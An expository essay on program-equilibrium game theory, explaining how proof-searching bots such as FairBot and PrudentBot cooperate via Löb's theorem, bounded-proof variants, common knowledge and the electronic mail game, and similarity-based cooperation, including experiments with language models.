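A proof system is a list of axioms and rules. A proof is a finite text in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. FairBot uses Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Peano Arithmetic can also express facts about programs and proofs, because any text can be coded as a number. A system is sound if everything it proves is true.

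As long as the proof system is sound, FairBot never pays a refuser, because the system can't prove that a refuser would pay. FairBot pays a program that always pays, because the proof that the program would pay is short. Soundness therefore keeps *b*, the chance of mistaking a refuser for a payer, at zero.

It is harder to see what two FairBots do. Ann's pays only if it finds a proof that Ben's would pay, and Ben's pays only if it finds a proof that Ann's would. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none of them got it right with a valid argument. Most expected both searches to reach their limits without finding a proof, so that both programs would refuse. Others said the programs would cooperate because cooperating is better, but neither program's decision depends on the payoffs.

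In fact both pay. Vladimir Slepnev first showed this in an unpublished draft, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

Write □*X* for "*X* has a proof in this system". We might expect a good system to be able to prove □*X* → *X* for every statement *X*, i.e., that if *X* has a proof, then *X* is true. Löb's theorem says that it can do so only for statements that it can prove anyway:

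If the system proves □*X* → *X*, then it proves *X*.

Critch illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture in number theory. Suppose the hypothesis is false. If the system could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, then it is true", it could also prove the hypothesis itself, and would be unsound. A sound system therefore can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

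The proof of the theorem uses a sentence about its own provability. For any *X*, logicians can construct a sentence *L* that is equivalent to

□*L* → *X*.

In words, *L* amounts to "if this sentence has a proof, then *X* is true". Now assume that the system proves □*X* → *X*.

1. Suppose that *L* has a proof. That proof also yields a proof of □*L* → *X*. The system can check the proof of *L* and so prove □*L*. Together these give a proof of *X*. Hence □*L* → □*X*.
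2. By assumption, □*X* → *X*. Hence □*L* → *X*.
3. This last statement is equivalent to *L*, so the system has now proved *L*.
4. Since *L* has a proof, the system can prove □*L*. Combined with step 2, this proves *X*.

### Why Ann and Ben both pay

Let *A* be "Ann pays if she loses the flip" and *B* be "Ben pays if he loses the flip". Ann and Ben have both submitted FairBot, perhaps in different programming languages. *A* is then true exactly when *B* is provable, and *B* is true exactly when *A* is provable. The derivation follows Barasz and colleagues.

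1. Ann's code gives □*B* → *A*, and Ben's gives □*A* → *B*.
2. A proof of "*A* and *B*" yields a proof of each part, so □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*).
3. From these two lines, □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).
4. By Löb's theorem, *A* and *B*.

The system can carry out all these steps, so *A* and *B* both have proofs. Ann's search finds a proof of *B*, Ben's finds a proof of *A*, and both pay.

The derivation never assumes that Ann or Ben pays, so it avoids the circular argument that Ann pays because Ben pays and Ben pays because Ann does. Its third line is a conditional. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains this step as supposing that a proof of cooperation exists and observing that each program's condition would then be satisfied. One can check this by reading the code, without running either program. Löb's theorem then turns the conditional into an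 unconditional statement. The self-reference is now inside the sentence *L*, which has a finite proof, so nobody has to write out a proof that there is a proof that there is a proof, and so on.

The matching rule, under which each agent pays if and only if the other does, had two fixed points. Requiring a proof of payment leaves only one. If both FairBots refused, *A* and *B* would be false, but the system proves both, and a sound system proves nothing false. Barasz and colleagues use a general result that the rules have exactly one solution when the agents' choices appear in them only inside statements about what is provable. That solution is mutual payment here because FairBot pays if there is a proof that the other agent pays, and otherwise refuses.

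Ann's program can't save her $100 by refusing to pay after it finds a proof of *B*. A program that refused at that point would be a different program, and Ben's FairBot would find no proof that it pays. Critch considers two FairBots that run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Neither output can affect the other, so a causal decision theorist would say that each should defect. But a FairBot can't defect while its opponent, another FairBot, cooperates.

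### A proof about the outcome that didn't happen

Suppose Ann loses the coin flip. Her program now has to decide whether to pay, and Ben's never will. Her proof still works because *B* is only the claim that Ben's program returns "pay" if its input is that he has lost. His code determines that output even if the program never receives that input.

*A* and *B* are therefore statements about policies. Ann's program would get the same result whether it looked for its proof before or after the flip, because how the coin landed is not a premise. "Ben would have paid" is here an ordinary fact about a text that Ann can read, although it usually sounds like a claim about a world that doesn't exist.

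The proof covers only what the programs do. If Ann can switch hers off after losing and keep her $100, then *A* is true of the program but not of her, so Ben hasn't proved that she will pay. The derivation shows that two people who want to commit themselves to paying can each make the commitment depend on the other's, but not that paying after a losing flip is rational.

### Refusing those who would pay anyone

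FairBot also pays a program that pays everybody, although Ann would get $50 more if it refused. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault, and they illustrate it with a deliberately silly example. You have a cold and are deciding whether to go out and infect your friends. The virus could mutate into something that would put you in hospital, but this is very unlikely whatever you do. One can model this as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, but nobody would feel obliged to spread the cold in return.

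A stricter program, PrudentBot, pays only if it can prove that the other program would pay PrudentBot and would refuse to pay DefectBot, a program that never pays. The second condition rules out programs that pay unconditionally.

| Ben's program | Value to Ann if she submits FairBot | Value to Ann if she submits PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|
| Always pays | +$450 | +$500 |
| Always refuses | $0 | $0 |
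| FairBot | +$450 | +$450 |
| PrudentBot | +$450 | +$450 |

PrudentBot needs a stronger proof system for the test against DefectBot. FairBot refuses DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot pays. Proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including that DefectBot pays. Peano Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot runs this test in a system that adds that consistency as an axiom. If it used Peano Arithmetic alone for both proofs, it would not pay copies of itself.

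Barasz and colleagues show that a program can't provably pay FairBot and still refuse an unconditional payer if it considers only proofs about how the opponent would treat it. Once the program provably pays FairBot, FairBot provably pays it back, so the program can't use those proofs to tell FairBot from an unconditional payer. It also has to consider how the opponent treats some other program.

Yudkowsky, a co-author of the paper, had asked for something like this in *Timeless Decision Theory*, where he wanted to cooperate only with agents whose cooperation depended on his own. FairBot doesn't meet this condition. PrudentBot comes much closer, but it tests what Ben's program would do against DefectBot, whereas Yudkowsky's condition is about what that program would do if PrudentBot itself refused to cooperate.

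The two can differ. Suppose Ben's program refuses the exact text of DefectBot and pays everyone else. PrudentBot can prove both things it requires, so it pays, even though Ben's program would have paid it anyway. Barasz and colleagues describe a related program, JustBot, which pays anyone who would pay FairBot, regardless of how they treat JustBot. They don't expect such a program to arise naturally. That seems a fair reason to be satisfied with PrudentBot in practice, but the demand is still only partly met. The paper's open problems also include games with more than two players, another case Yudkowsky hadn't solved.

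No program does best against every opponent. Some programs base their choices only on what they can prove about their opponents' behaviour. If any two such programs ever act differently against a program of this kind, some third program of the same kind pays one and refuses the other. For example, TrollBot pays only programs that provably pay DefectBot, so PrudentBot, which doesn't pay DefectBot, gets nothing from it.

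### Proofs of limited length

The programs so far can search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch limits FairBot to proofs of at most *k* characters. If *k* is too small for any proof, two of these programs refuse to pay each other. Critch uses a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length to prove that they pay each other once *k* is large enough.

The limited version works because the required proof grows much more slowly than the limit. The proof has to include *k*, but writing down a limit of a trillion characters takes only 13 digits. If the system can also check its own proofs without making them too much longer, the argument fits within *k* characters for every *k* above some threshold. The theorem guarantees that this threshold exists but doesn't give its size.

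The two programs can differ. Critch's theorem covers any pair that pay whenever they find a proof that the other would pay, provided that they search longer when the other's text is longer. Their search limits can also differ, as long as both are large enough. Ben can therefore write his program differently from Ann's and add other conditions under which it pays, and Ann's program will still pay his.

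*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) calls the program with a limit DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and compares it with CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other would defect. If proofs are limited to ten characters, CUPOD pays a program that always refuses, because proving even this obvious fact takes more than ten characters. If the limit is a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, CUPOD finds the proof and refuses.

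Finding a proof can take far longer than checking one. For simplicity, Critch and colleagues have their programs try every string of characters in alphabetical order. With 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 characters. Real theorem provers search much more efficiently, and Critch and colleagues expect their results to hold for those too. They also argue that proof could be more efficient than mutual simulation if a program began with the hypotheses most likely to end the loop.

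### When one program pays by default

Suppose Ann submits DUPOC and Ben submits CUPOD, with the same limit. Ann's program refuses unless it can prove that Ben's pays, and Ben's pays unless it can prove that Ann's refuses. Critch and colleagues left this match as an open problem. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, solve it for a particular proof system. They call the programs DupocBot and CupodBot.

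Their system is Peano Arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for each action. An extra axiom makes one symbol equal to 0 and the other equal to 1, without specifying which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. Exchanging the two action symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, because the axioms of arithmetic don't involve the actions and the extra axiom is symmetric between them.

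Swapping "pay" and "refuse" in DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot, and the reverse. If both programs are changed this way at once, every search succeeds or fails as before, but each program returns the opposite action. CupodBot, now in DupocBot's place, therefore does the opposite of what DupocBot did. Since this is the original match with the players' seats exchanged, the two programs must always act differently, so exactly one of them pays. DupocBot never pays a refuser, so CupodBot pays and DupocBot refuses.

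This holds for every limit. Ann gets $500 and Ben loses $50. Her program found no proof that his pays, and his found no proof that hers refuses, though both statements are true. The result depends on the exact symmetry of this proof system, and another system might favour one action by making proofs about it slightly shorter.

Two DupocBots pay each other when the limit is large, so by the same exchange two CupodBots refuse each other. Löb's theorem guarantees a proof of mutual refusal, and both programs act on it, even though CupodBot sounds more generous because it pays by default.

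Löb's theorem also shows that a published example is wrong. Critch and colleagues described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will defect", and said that it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues show that it defects against everyone once its proof-search limit is large enough. A proof that the program defects would also prove the conditional, because the premise "I cooperate" would be false. The program would find that proof and defect. By Löb's theorem, it therefore defects against any opponent.

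### What Lean checked

Mistakes of this sort are easy to make by hand, so Duclaux and colleagues wrote their results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The code is about 159,000 lines long and assumes no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Language models wrote most of it to the researchers' design, but this doesn't affect the proofs' validity because Lean checks them all. A reader still has to trust an existing library of logic and ten definitions, including those of the length of a proof and what it means for a program to pay.

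Lean confirmed the result for DupocBot against CupodBot and the mutual payment of two DupocBots. It also checked a step that Critch and colleagues had assumed. Their argument requires that the system can check a proof with a second proof that isn't much longer, and they took the second length to be proportional to the first. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound for their system, in which the second length grows as the sixteenth power of the first. This is enough because the argument applies the bound only to proofs that are very short compared with the limit.

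Twelve programs make 78 pairs, including each program paired with itself. Duclaux and colleagues settle 69 of them. The other nine depend on an open question about how long it takes to prove that a search has failed.

A proof of what a program does after its search fails can be longer than the search's own limit. For example, a program might search for a proof, at most *k* symbols long, that it refuses, then pay if it finds one and refuse otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then pay and the system would have proved something false. So the search fails and the program refuses. A failed search of *k* symbols therefore can't always come with a proof, within *k* symbols, of what the program does as a result, because this program would find that proof and pay.

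PrudentBot runs into this difficulty. Barasz and colleagues expected all their results to carry over to programs with suitable limits. In the version that Duclaux and colleagues study, both of PrudentBot's tests use the same system and limit. To show that another PrudentBot refuses DefectBot, it has to prove that a search fails. Two PrudentBots pay each other if that proof fits within the limit and refuse otherwise. Nobody knows whether it fits, so the program closest to Yudkowsky's demand may not pay its own copy when both have this limit.

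### What the two sides still have to agree on

Everything so far depends on the proof system being sound. Suppose there is no limit on proof length and Ann's system includes the false axiom that Peano Arithmetic contains a contradiction. Ben submits a program that pays only if there is such a contradiction. Ann's program proves that Ben's will pay, so Ann's pays, but Ben's does not.

Ann and Ben don't need identical systems, though. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots still pay each other as long as some system they share can carry out Löb's argument and prove that both programs accept its proofs. The full systems may even contradict each other. For example, a FairBot with an axiom that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent still pays one with an axiom that it is consistent.

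The programs also have to be readable. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, even for someone who has the whole of it. Simulation doesn't have this problem, because one can run a program without understanding it. People are harder still to read. Barasz and colleagues think that our ability to read each other bears only the slightest resemblance to an exchange of code. They consider governments and companies closer cases, but not straightforward ones. Critch and colleagues are more hopeful about institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws, although bylaws rarely determine every decision as code does. (Programs that get only partial information about each other are a separate case.)

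Even with perfect proofs, mutual refusal remains an equilibrium. If either player submits a program that always refuses, the other can do no better than $0. Duclaux and colleagues worked out the equilibria for a set of eight programs playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. Some equilibria lead to certain cooperation and others to certain defection. DupocBot is the only program that both players use, at least some of the time, in every fully cooperative equilibrium. In simulations where the more successful programs spread, all 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation. Those figures assume that the unsettled proofs about failed searches don't fit within the limit. If they do fit, about 96% of the populations reached full cooperation.

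Proof also doesn't settle which bargain the parties should make. Ben could do a smaller favour instead of the usual one. Suppose Ann's program pays only if it can prove that Ben's would do the usual favour, while Ben's offers only the smaller one, and only if it can prove that Ann's would pay. Ann's finds no proof and refuses, so Ben's refuses too. Each gets $0, although either bargain would have been better for both. If Ann's program accepted either favour, Ben would have an incentive to offer the smaller one. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that programs like theirs turn other games into bargaining problems, but don't show how to solve them.

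With more players, there may be no stable bargain. *Timeless Decision Theory* includes a puzzle from the economist Robin Hanson in which ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote. Six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six then offer the four outsiders an eighth each and keep a quarter each, so all six members of the new majority do better. Another group can then outbid them in the same way, and this can continue forever. A commenter pointed out that cooperative game theory calls this an empty core. Each agent could prove that the others would keep to a division, but for every division some majority would prefer to submit different programs.

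## Is common knowledge of decision procedures needed?

Most versions of the bet require far less than common knowledge. Two programs that search for proofs can both pay even though neither takes into account what information the other has about it. But Drescher's two players could cooperate only if their competence was common knowledge.

### What each party has to know

In Nesov's bet, the counterpart has to know the bettor's policy, and the bettor has to be confident enough that the counterpart is honest and predicts well. The share of requests that are honest, multiplied by the honest counterparts' discrimination, has to be above 1%. If a bettor thinks that one request in five is honest and that honest counterparts have a discrimination of 10%, the product is 2%, which is enough.

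The bettor doesn't have to consider whether the counterpart knows how confident the bettor is. A bettor who would refuse out of suspicion has a policy of refusing, and a good predictor will predict that.

Programs that rely on proof need each other's text and a proof system that both accept, but neither needs to know whether the other has received its text. Suppose each program has a 1% chance of not receiving the other's text, and refuses to pay if it doesn't receive it. Ann's and Ben's programs then each pay 99% of the time, so Ann and Ben can each expect 0.99 × $450 = $445.50, which is only $4.50 less than if the texts always arrived.

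Symmetry reasoning requires more. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky's argument for cooperating starts from common knowledge that both players are timeless agents. Without common knowledge, a small mistake can prevent cooperation. For example, Ann and Ben reason alike, and each knows it, but Ann wrongly believes that Ben thinks she always refuses to cooperate. She expects him to refuse, so she refuses too. If Ben has noticed her mistake, he also refuses. The same thing can happen if Ann is right about what Ben thinks of her but wrong about what he thinks she thinks of him, and so on for further levels of belief.

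| Version | What each party needs |
|---|---|
| Original bet | The counterpart needs to know the bettor's policy, and the bettor needs enough confidence in the counterpart's honesty and discrimination |
| Programs that pay exact copies | The other program's text |
| Programs that simulate each other | The ability to run the other program |
| Programs that search for proofs | The other program's text and a shared proof system |
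| Symmetry reasoning | Common knowledge that both reason alike, or something close to it |

### Two definitions of common knowledge

Nobody can check an endless list of statements about who knows what. The philosopher David Lewis and the mathematician Robert Aumann each replaced the list with a checkable condition.

Lewis gave his account in *Convention* (1969). Imagine that Ann and Ben sit at the same table while a referee reads both their programs aloud. Let *S* be the reading and let *X* be the fact that both programs pay on proof. On Lewis's account, *X* is common knowledge between them if

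1. both have reason to believe that *S* happened,
2. *S* gives both of them reason to believe that both have reason to believe that *S* happened, and
3. *S* gives both of them reason to believe *X*.

Ann has reason to believe *X* because she heard the reading. She also has reason to believe that Ben heard it. If she assumes that he draws the same conclusions from it, she has reason to believe that he has reason to believe *X*. She can repeat this step indefinitely. Lewis's definition concerns reasons for belief, so Ann and Ben never have to work through the levels. But they need to share standards of inference, and each needs reason to believe that they share them.

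Aumann's definition, from *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), starts with a list of all the possible states of the world. For each player, it groups together the states that the player can't tell apart. Ann knows a fact if it holds in every state that she can't tell apart from the real one. *M*(ω) is the set of all states one can reach from the real state ω by repeatedly moving to a state that Ann or Ben can't tell apart from the current one. A fact is common knowledge at ω if it holds in every state in *M*(ω).

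A single state where the fact fails, even at the end of a very long chain, therefore prevents common knowledge. But even full common knowledge may not be enough for Ann and Ben to cooperate, because the rule of paying exactly when the other does still has two fixed points, one where both pay and one where neither does.

### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that players can have a great many levels of knowledge and still behave very differently from players with common knowledge. His example is closely related to the coordinated attack problem, in which two generals can win only by attacking together but must plan the attack through messengers who may not arrive.

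In a version with Ann and Ben, each decides whether to stay at home or go to market. Each gets $2 if both stay on a quiet day or both go on a market day, and nothing if both make the wrong choice for the day. If only one goes, that person loses $4 and the other gets nothing. The chance of a quiet day is 51% and of a market day 49%, the same odds as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*.

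Only Ann learns what kind of day it is. On a market day, her computer automatically sends Ben's a message. Ben's computer confirms that the message arrived, Ann's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. The computers send 100 messages on average, and each player sees how many their own computer has sent.

1. On a quiet day, Ann's computer sends nothing. Ann stays, because going can't earn her more.
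2. Ben has received nothing. Either it is a quiet day, which had a chance of 51%, or it is a market day and the first message got lost, which had a chance of 0.49%. It is about 99% likely that the day is quiet and Ann is at home, so Ben stays.
3. Ann's computer has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either her message got lost, with a chance of 1%, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost, with a chance of 0.99%. It is therefore 50.25% likely that Ben received nothing and is staying at home. Going is worth at most 0.4975 × $2 − 0.5025 × $4, or about −$1.02, so Ann stays.
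4. Ben's computer has sent one confirmation and received no answer. Either the confirmation got lost or Ann's answer did, with the same odds as before. If the confirmation got lost, Ann is in the position described in step 3 and is staying at home. So Ben stays.

Each further message leads to the same calculation. After a hundred messages, Ann and Ben both know that it is a market day, and each knows that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels. They still stay at home and miss the $2. If it were common knowledge that it was a market day, both could go.

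Under Aumann's definition, a market day is never common knowledge, however many messages the computers exchange. Whoever is waiting for an answer can't tell whether their last message or the reply to it got lost, so each state is linked to one in which the computers sent one message fewer, and these links lead back to the quiet day.

The confirmations cause the trouble. Suppose the computers send only the first message and never confirm it. On a market day, Ann knows there is a 99% chance that Ben received it. If he goes whenever he receives it, going is worth 0.99 × $2 − 0.01 × $4 = $1.94 to her, so she goes. Ben knows this, so he goes too when he receives the message, and they do better than before with fewer levels of knowledge.

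*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) gets a similar result with a mediator who informs both players, so that neither starts out knowing more than the other. If messages fail rarely enough, the players can coordinate on the riskier and more rewarding choice when the game is at most mutual knowledge, meaning only that both know it. If the mediator's two messages fail independently, the limit for Ann and Ben is a failure rate of one third, where 2/3 × $2 equals 1/3 × $4. But *Faulty Communication* finds that coordination still fails, as in Rubinstein's game, when the timing of messages is more realistic than two computers taking turns, and when more than two players meet in public but never all together.

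### How much belief is enough

Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a weaker condition, common *p*-belief, in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (1989). A player *p*-believes a fact if they give it a probability of at least *p*. The fact is common *p*-belief if everyone *p*-believes it, everyone *p*-believes that everyone *p*-believes it, and so on. If *p* is 90%, Ann must be at least 90% sure of the fact and at least 90% sure that Ben is at least 90% sure of it.

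As with common knowledge, one doesn't have to check each level separately. It is enough to find an event that everyone *p*-believes whenever it happens, and that makes everyone *p*-believe the fact. Monderer and Samet proved that when *p* is close to 1, an equilibrium under common knowledge of the game remains at least approximately an equilibrium under common *p*-belief.

How high *p* has to be depends on the stakes. If acting together gains each player *G*, and acting alone loses *L*, a player should act when the chance that the other will act is above

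*L*/(*G* + *L*).

In the market game, this is 4/6, or about 67%. When the first message has arrived but Ann is still waiting for a confirmation, she is only 49.7% sure that it arrived. Later messages don't help, because whoever is waiting is always 49.7% sure that the last message arrived. So a market day never becomes common *p*-belief for any *p* above 49.7%, and the players stay at home. When the mediator's messages both arrive, each player is 99% sure that the other's did, which is more than enough.

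The stakes in the two-sided bet require much less trust. If Ann and Ben are Gauthier's constrained maximizers, each pays when the other's chance of paying is above 50/500, or 10%.

| Arrangement | Strongest common belief | Enough for the market game (67%)? | Enough for the two-sided bet (10%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless confirmations | 49.7% | No | Yes |
| Mediator | 99% | Yes | Yes |

Suppose instead that Ann says in her first message that she is a constrained maximizer, and the computers confirm it endlessly as before. If the message doesn't arrive, Ben still refuses. But once Ann has sent it, paying is worth 0.4975 × $450 − 0.5025 × $50, or about $199, to her if Ben pays whenever he receives it. So she pays, and Ben pays too if he receives the message. The chain of reasoning that kept them both at home therefore fails at its third step.

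Both parties could still refuse, since mutual refusal remains a fixed point of the bet, but their doubts no longer force them to. At these stakes, symmetry reasoning can therefore work with a fairly weak common belief that they reason alike. It would need a much stronger one if the loss from paying alone were nearly as large as the gain from mutual payment.

### Does doubt grow with every level?

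The commenter who proposed assuming a random choice at the bottom of the regress argued that Ann can't predict Ben perfectly, so her estimate of his preferences contains an error. She also has to estimate his estimate of her preferences, and so on, and the error grows at each step. The payoffs don't grow, so at some depth the error is far larger than the payoffs, and Ann can do no better than assign a 50% probability to Ben paying.

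But growing error doesn't lead to refusal as quickly as this suggests. Suppose Ann's policy reaches Ben through a chain of guesses, each with an independent 5% chance of reversing the answer. After *n* guesses, Ben's discrimination between a payer and a refuser is 0.9ⁿ. A policy of paying in the two-sided bet is worthwhile only if this is above 10%. It is 10.9% after 21 guesses and 9.8% after 22, so the policy is still worthwhile with 21 levels of doubt, far more than people are likely to work through.

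Refusing also follows only if Ben's choice at the bottom is both hard to predict and independent of Ann's. Ann may have no idea whether Ben will pay and still be 80% sure that he will do whatever she does. If she treats her own choice as evidence of his, that is enough reason to pay.

The comment mentions avoiding the levels by turning the recursion into a closed-form solution, a formula that gives the answer without going through each step. The argument from Löb's theorem is a solution of this kind, since Ann's program reads Ben's text once and never predicts his prediction of its prediction. If Ann can't read Ben perfectly, she makes one error instead of a growing series of them.

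### How many misreadings can the bet bear?

Suppose Ann and Ben each pay when they judge the other to be a conditional payer, meaning someone who follows this same policy. They judge this from signs such as a line in a program or a habit of keeping promises. Let *a* be the probability of recognizing a conditional payer, and *b* the probability of mistaking a refuser for one.

If Ann follows the policy and so does Ben, he reads her correctly with probability *a*, which is worth $500*a* to her. She reads him correctly with the same probability, which costs her $50*a*. Her policy is therefore worth $450*a*. If she always refuses, he still mistakes her for a conditional payer with probability *b*, so refusing is worth $500*b*. Following the policy is better when

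450*a* > 500*b*, or *b* < 0.9*a*.

This leaves a lot of room for error. If conditional payers recognise each other 80% of the time, they can mistake refusers for conditional payers up to 72% of the time. If they recognise each other only 20% of the time, the limit is 18%. The original bet would be stricter at the same odds. It would require *a* − *b* to exceed 10 percentage points, so in the 20% case *b* would have to be below 10%. The limit is looser here because Ann pays only when she reads Ben as a conditional payer, so parties who rarely recognise each other also rarely pay.

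When both parties are conditional payers, Ann's skill matters less than Ben's. If she recognises him with probability *a*₁, while his chances of reading a conditional payer and a refuser as conditional payers are *a*₂ and *b*₂, she should follow the policy when

*a*₂ − *b*₂ > 0.1 × *a*₁.

Even if she recognises him every time, and so pays whenever she loses, he needs a discrimination of only 10%. She has to judge how well he reads her, but she doesn't need to know what he thinks of her skill.

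Her own mistakes cost more once refusers are common. Suppose that a share *g* of the people she might meet are conditional payers and the rest always refuse. The policy is then worth $450*ga* − $50(1 − *g*)*b*, and refusing is worth $500*gb*, so she should follow the policy when

*b* < *a* × 9*g*/(9*g* + 1).

| Conditional payers among those met | Limit on *b* | Limit on *b* if *a* is 80% |
|---|---|---|
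| 100% | 90% of *a* | 72% |
| 50% | 82% of *a* | 65% |
| 10% | 47% of *a* | 38% |
| 1% | 8% of *a* | 7% |

Reading people well matters much more when there are few conditional payers. If a refuser can perfectly copy the signs Ann looks for, *b* equals *a*, and the policy does worse than refusal however well she recognises honest partners.

### Cooperating with similar agents

Ann might know only how similar Ben's program is to hers. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies games in which each player submits a policy and then sees a single number measuring how different the two policies are. A typical policy cooperates if the difference is below some threshold and defects otherwise.

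They prove that, under certain assumptions, it is rational to cooperate more with an opponent who seems similar. They also prove that if one player in an equilibrium acts as it would towards a very different opponent, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Cooperation therefore depends on both players acting on the similarity they observe.

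In the two-sided bet, Ann and Ben could pay whenever the number is low enough. If the number is low enough with probability *a* when both follow the rule, and with probability *b* when one of them always refuses, then *b* again has to be below 0.9*a*, by the same calculation as before. Ann and Ben see the same number, so they make their mistakes together. This doesn't change the result, because Ann's expected gain is the amount she expects to receive minus the amount she expects to pay.

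*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) defines an equilibrium for players who treat similarity as evidence. When a player considers switching to another strategy, it assumes the other player will make the same switch with probability *s*. If *s* is 0, this gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium, and if *s* is 1, the players choose whatever is best for both to do together.

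In the two-sided bet, a payer who considers refusing compares $450 with (1 − *s*) × $500, and keeps paying if the similarity *s* is above 10%. A refuser switches to paying at the same threshold. Above it, mutual refusal is no longer stable, whereas common knowledge alone leaves it stable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Kundu and colleagues use, the threshold is 50%. They note that a causal decision theorist wouldn't accept this reasoning at any level of similarity.

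The number also has to be informative about what the other player will do. Kundu and colleagues told nine language models how similar they were to their opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated by 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Kundu and colleagues then computed real scores for five of the models, both by comparing their answers to test questions and by having the models judge each other's answers and reasoning. Apart from answer comparisons on one very hard test, the scores all fell between 62% and 99%, even though one of the five was GPT 5.4 mini. A score that high is often enough to make the other models cooperate with a player that will defect. Refusers and cooperators got nearly the same scores, so *b* was close to *a*. Some models also cooperated when told that the score came from random coin tosses.

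### Programs that are only partly readable

Duclaux and colleagues study programs that have only partial information about each other. Each program receives probabilities for which program its opponent is. They prove that this information is useless if each player can always find a substitute program that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. The only stable outcomes without randomising are then those of the original game, which for Ann and Ben means mutual refusal.

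Like simulation, testing a program on a set of cases fails if the program can distinguish the tests from the real bet.

Duclaux and colleagues use the same eight programs in these experiments as in their simulations with fully readable code. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. Each program is given the probability that its opponent is each of the possible programs. These probabilities are higher either for programs that act like the real opponent or for programs with similar code. Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). A program cooperates if the probability that its opponent is one it would cooperate with reaches a set level, which they call its caution. They tested 101 levels of transparency and nine levels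 of caution.

At each level of caution, full cooperation was possible only at or above a threshold level of transparency. With caution at 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for information about behaviour and 0.07 for information about code. Eight equally likely programs amount to three bits of uncertainty, so 0.07 corresponds to about a fifth of a bit. With caution at 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and all the simulated populations reached it. For programs that required certainty, full cooperation was possible only with full transparency.

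Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency where they cycled without settling. The thresholds also depend on the assumption that programs can't prove within their limits that certain searches fail. If they can, populations still reach full cooperation at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold.

These programs act on probabilities, so they lose the protection that proof gave them and may pay a refuser they have mistaken for another opponent. They also evaluate each possible opponent by what it would do if it knew exactly whom it faced. Ann's program may therefore pay because Ben's would pay if it were sure it faced hers, while Ben's program refuses because it isn't sure. A program could avoid this mistake by reasoning about what the other has been able to learn, but that would bring back the levels of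 knowledge that proof had made unnecessary.

The experiments also assume that the list of eight programs is common knowledge, whereas someone who meets a stranger has no such list. Ann may be unsure which program Ben submitted, but she knows it is one of the eight, and she knows that he knows this about hers.
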